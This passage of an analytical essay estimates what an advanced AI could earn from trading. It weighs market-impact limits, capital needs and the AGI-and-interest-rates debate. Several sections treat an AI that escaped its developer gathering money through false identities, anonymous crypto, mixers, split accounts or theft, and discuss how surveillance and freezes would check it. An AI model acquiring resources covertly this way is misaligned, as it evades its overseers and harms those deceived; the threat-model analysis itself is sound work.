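One trader probably could not make $304 billion a year from US shares, since all the world's banks and trading firms together took in about $375 billion from every kind of market in 2025. The last row also uses orders larger than any on which researchers have tested the law, but the AI would still make about $240 billion if it never traded more than 10% of a share's volume.

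The least realistic assumption is that nobody else would react. Market makers would lose first, because they would keep selling to the AI at prices that were too low and buying from it at prices that were too high. The AI would make $24 billion in a month of 20 trading days, while trading firms other than banks earned $30.2 billion from market making in all of 2025. Market makers couldn't absorb such losses for long, so they would start moving their prices much further in response to each day's net buying. Rivals would notice that prices kept following that buying and would copy the trades. Investors who didn't need to trade would wait or buy an index fund.

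In Kyle's model, market makers know how good the forecaster is, and the forecaster's profit rises only in proportion to the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. In this example, a trader who is right 55% of the time has a correlation of 0.1 and one who is right 95% of the time has a correlation of 0.9, so the better trader would make nine times as much.

That figure is probably too low, since Quadrature already makes $8.7 billion a year. Quadrature doesn't publish the accuracy of its forecasts, but if their correlation is 0.1, a ninefold improvement would bring in about $78 billion a year, twice Jane Street's revenue in 2025. The AI would make less if noise traders traded less, and much less if other firms had the same AI. With ten equally good forecasters in Kyle's model, each would make about $4.5 billion a year.

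A lone AI with far better forecasts than anyone else might therefore make tens of billions of dollars a year. If it improved suddenly, it could make more for a few weeks, until market makers noticed. It could make hundreds of billions a year only if other traders kept losing money without changing how they trade.

### How much money would an AI need?

Renting computers costs little compared with what trading can earn. Suppose an advanced AI chip costs $3 an hour to rent. A thousand of them would cost $26 million a year, which Quadrature makes in less than one trading day. Even an AI with $1 million that earned Medallion's 66% a year could rent 25 chips with its profits. Capacity would hardly limit an account this small, because its orders would barely move prices.

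Competing with a leading AI company would take far more money. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. A trader making $78 billion a year would need more than eleven years to earn that much. It could start sooner by borrowing or selling shares, as AI companies do, but lenders and shareholders would want to know how long its profits would last.

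Nobody has come close to controlling a large share of the world's wealth by trading. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the value of the world's balance sheets at $500 trillion or more. Even the $83 billion that Citadel had made for its investors by the end of 2024 is less than 0.02% of $500 trillion. A trader making $78 billion a year would need about 640 years to earn a tenth of it, or $50 trillion, and more than 160 years even at the implausible rate of $304 billion a year. Investing the profits wouldn't speed this up much, because other people's investments would be growing too.

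Trading profits also depend on starting capital, and an AI that escaped from its developer would probably begin with very little. *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* (Xu and Shulman, 2021) suggests that the developer would have 100 to 1,000,000 times as many resources as the AI. If the developer had $100 billion, the AI would have between $100,000 and $1 billion.

At Medallion's 66% a year, $1 million would take about 18 years to become $10 billion. But a much better forecaster would grow faster. In the example above, an AI that spread its money over the 1,000 shares every day, without borrowing, would need the following times if trading costs were zero:

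| Right about direction | Average gain per day | Time from $1 million to $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.2% | 18 years |
| 60% | 0.4% | 9 years |
| 95% | 1.8% | 2 years |

A lack of money would hold back a slightly superhuman trader for many years, but a near-perfect one for only about two. Outside investors could shorten that time. The hedge fund Situational Awareness may have raised as much as $20 billion within months, and its record was far weaker evidence of skill than 950 correct forecasts out of 1,000 in a single day would be.

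### Selling the AI's work instead

An AI that could forecast markets this well could probably do a lot of other valuable work. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune. Trading can still bring in more money and be more profitable. Jane Street brought in about $40 billion in the second quarter, and it kept 64% of its revenue as profit in the first quarter. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter.

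But selling AI services and trading grow in different ways. A company that pays an AI to write software can gain more from the software than it pays, so both sides have reason to do more business. Taking on a customer in another industry doesn't make the software worth less to the first. Alpha comes out of other traders' returns, so it depends on people who are willing to lose money, and every extra dollar invested in a forecast earns less than the one before. The market for AI services has other limits, such as the supply of chips and competition on price.

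A developer also has to choose between trading with its forecasting AI and selling access to it. If it sold the same forecasts to a hundred funds, they would compete away most of the profit. A developer whose AI has a real trading advantage therefore has a good reason to keep the AI secret, much as Renaissance does with its models.

An escaped AI might do better by selling its work than by trading. As the title of Xu and Shulman's essay suggests, its most valuable asset would be itself. It could do paid work without starting capital, though it would need customers who didn't ask many questions.

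### Accounts, surveillance and seizure

An AI would need an account to trade shares, and brokers have to check their customers' identities. An AI working for a hedge fund would use the fund's accounts. One acting alone would have to use a false identity, or persuade or pay someone to open an account, and that person could keep the money or report the AI.

Cryptocurrency is easier to get into. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* (2025) explains that anyone can create as many addresses as they like, each with a public and a private cryptographic key. Nobody has to give a name. Payments between addresses are public, though services called mixers make them harder to trace. This would be enough for an AI that wanted a few million dollars and could find a company willing to rent it computers for cryptocurrency. Large orders would still be costly, since Donier and Bonart found the square-root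 law in Bitcoin trading too.

An AI that ignored the law might steal instead of trading. Levine (2025), in *AI Can Steal Crypto Now*, jokes that if people asked a superintelligence how to make money, its best answer would be to "steal everyone's crypto". Theft doesn't need good forecasts or someone to take the losing side of a trade, but the thief still moves the price when it sells the stolen assets.

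An AI would find it harder to hide its trading as the sums grew. In the United States, anyone who trades $20 million of listed shares in a day must register with the SEC as a large trader, and the AI in the upper-bound estimate would buy or sell short about $200 billion of shares a day. It could split its trading among thousands of accounts, but prices would respond to the total, so market makers would notice even if no single account looked unusual. Regulators also look for people who trade just before important news. A court can freeze a brokerage account, and the companies behind some dollar-linked cryptocurrencies can freeze their coins. An AI's trading profits would therefore give it power only as long as people let it keep and spend them. A company that openly used its own AI to trade would have fewer of these problems.

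### Trading on secrets about AI

An AI developer could also profit from knowing about its own progress before anyone else. Suppose it is about to release a model that will cut the value of a group of software companies by 20%. About $10 billion of the group's shares trade each day, and their daily volatility is 2%. The developer sells $10 billion of the shares short over several weeks and buys them back after the announcement. If the square-root law holds for an order this large, price impact costs an average of 1.3% each way, and the developer makes about $1.7 billion, a tenth of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

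The law might not allow an AI developer to trade on private information. Employees who trade on their company's secrets can be liable even if they buy another company's shares, as a US jury found in 2024 in the case of a drug company executive. A developer trading on its own information may face less legal risk, because it isn't deceiving an employer. But it often has other companies' secrets, such as its customers' plans, and those customers might leave if they thought it was betting against them.

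A developer's trades could also give the secret away. In the 1950s the economist Armen Alchian worked out from share prices that the United States had used lithium in its hydrogen bomb tests. Shares in lithium producers had risen by 461%, while shares in producers of other possible materials had hardly moved. His employer, the research organisation RAND, suppressed the paper. Once the developer had made a few successful bets against other companies, traders would have a strong reason to watch for the next one.

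### Do markets already expect transformative AI?

The Alchian story comes from *AGI and the EMH* (2023), in which Chow, Halperin and Mazlish asked whether bond prices reflect the possibility of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. If they don't, anyone who can see it coming has a chance to make an enormous profit.

Their argument depends on real interest rates, which are rates after subtracting inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to die. Either way there is less money to lend, and interest rates should rise. The standard formula is

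r = d + s × g

where r is the real interest rate, d is how much people discount the future (including the risk that they won't be alive), g is the growth rate, and s measures how much people want to keep their spending steady over time. With d at 1% and s at 1, a rise in growth from 2% to 30% would raise the real interest rate from 3% to 31%.

Chow and colleagues put forecasts of AI progress into a version of this formula that allows for uncertainty. They assumed transformative AI would have a 15% chance of causing human extinction, and would otherwise raise growth to 30% a year. With a 45% chance of it arriving by 2043, the 30-year real rate should have been 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if nobody expected it. The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. A 50% chance by 2027 would have added 13 percentage points.

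"AGI and the EMH" concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong. It leaned towards trusting the market, but suggested that readers who disagreed bet on interest rates rising. Existing bonds lose value when rates rise, and a rise of three percentage points would cut the value of the $17 trillion of US government bonds held by private investors by about 12%, or $2 trillion. Counting only bonds with more than ten years left, the paper estimated that "easily $1 trillion" was at stake.

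A trader couldn't make anything like $1 trillion from this, though. That is how much the bonds' owners would lose, and to gain it all, a trader would have to sell short every one of those bonds before the price moved. A trader who sold 5% of them short at the old price would make $50 billion, more than three times what Paulson's firm made in 2007.

*No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* objects that well-informed investors have no reason to make the bet. It gives the example of a machine that will pay out $100 one day after transformative AI arrives. By then its owner will be either dead or so rich that $100 makes no difference. The machine will be worthless to whoever owns it on the last day, so nobody should pay for it the day before, or on any earlier day. The investor Peter Thiel made a similar point in an essay for the Hoover Institution, writing that people who bet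 on the apocalypse lose either way.

Chow and colleagues were counting on interest rates rising before transformative AI arrives, which would give investors time to spend their profits. But the author replies that rates would rise only if tens of millions of people decided to save less, because even the richest investors can't spend enough to affect the world's supply of savings. Investors would therefore be betting on when ordinary savers change their minds. A comment on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix to *AGI and the EMH*, adds that nobody will pay an analyst to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%.

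A commenter named Carl countered that investors could profit from expecting AI soon. He wrote that people who foresaw its progress had "already made a lot of money investing in Nvidia, DeepMind and OpenAI", and that he knew many investors who were still making that bet. They bet on AI shares rather than interest rates because the returns were better. They also thought property might keep its value after transformative AI, in which case owning part of an AI company could matter a great deal.

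The post's author agreed. The author had accepted the assumption that AI would bring either extinction or riches for everyone in order to show that Chow and colleagues' conclusion still didn't follow, but thought the assumption unrealistic and edited the post to say so. By the end of the exchange, both thought that low interest rates were weak evidence of when AI would arrive, and that investors could bet on it in other ways.

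Chow and colleagues had avoided using share prices as evidence because share prices can't reflect the risk of extinction, and because higher interest rates make a company's future profits worth less today. But AI shares rose enormously over the next three years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had commented on their paper, later bet his Situational Awareness fund on such shares.

An AI might have more reason than a human investor to bet on rising interest rates. If it wanted money to buy computers before transformative AI arrived, it wouldn't matter that money might be worthless afterwards. But rates would still have to rise in time for it to buy them, and that would depend on when millions of savers came to expect transformative AI.
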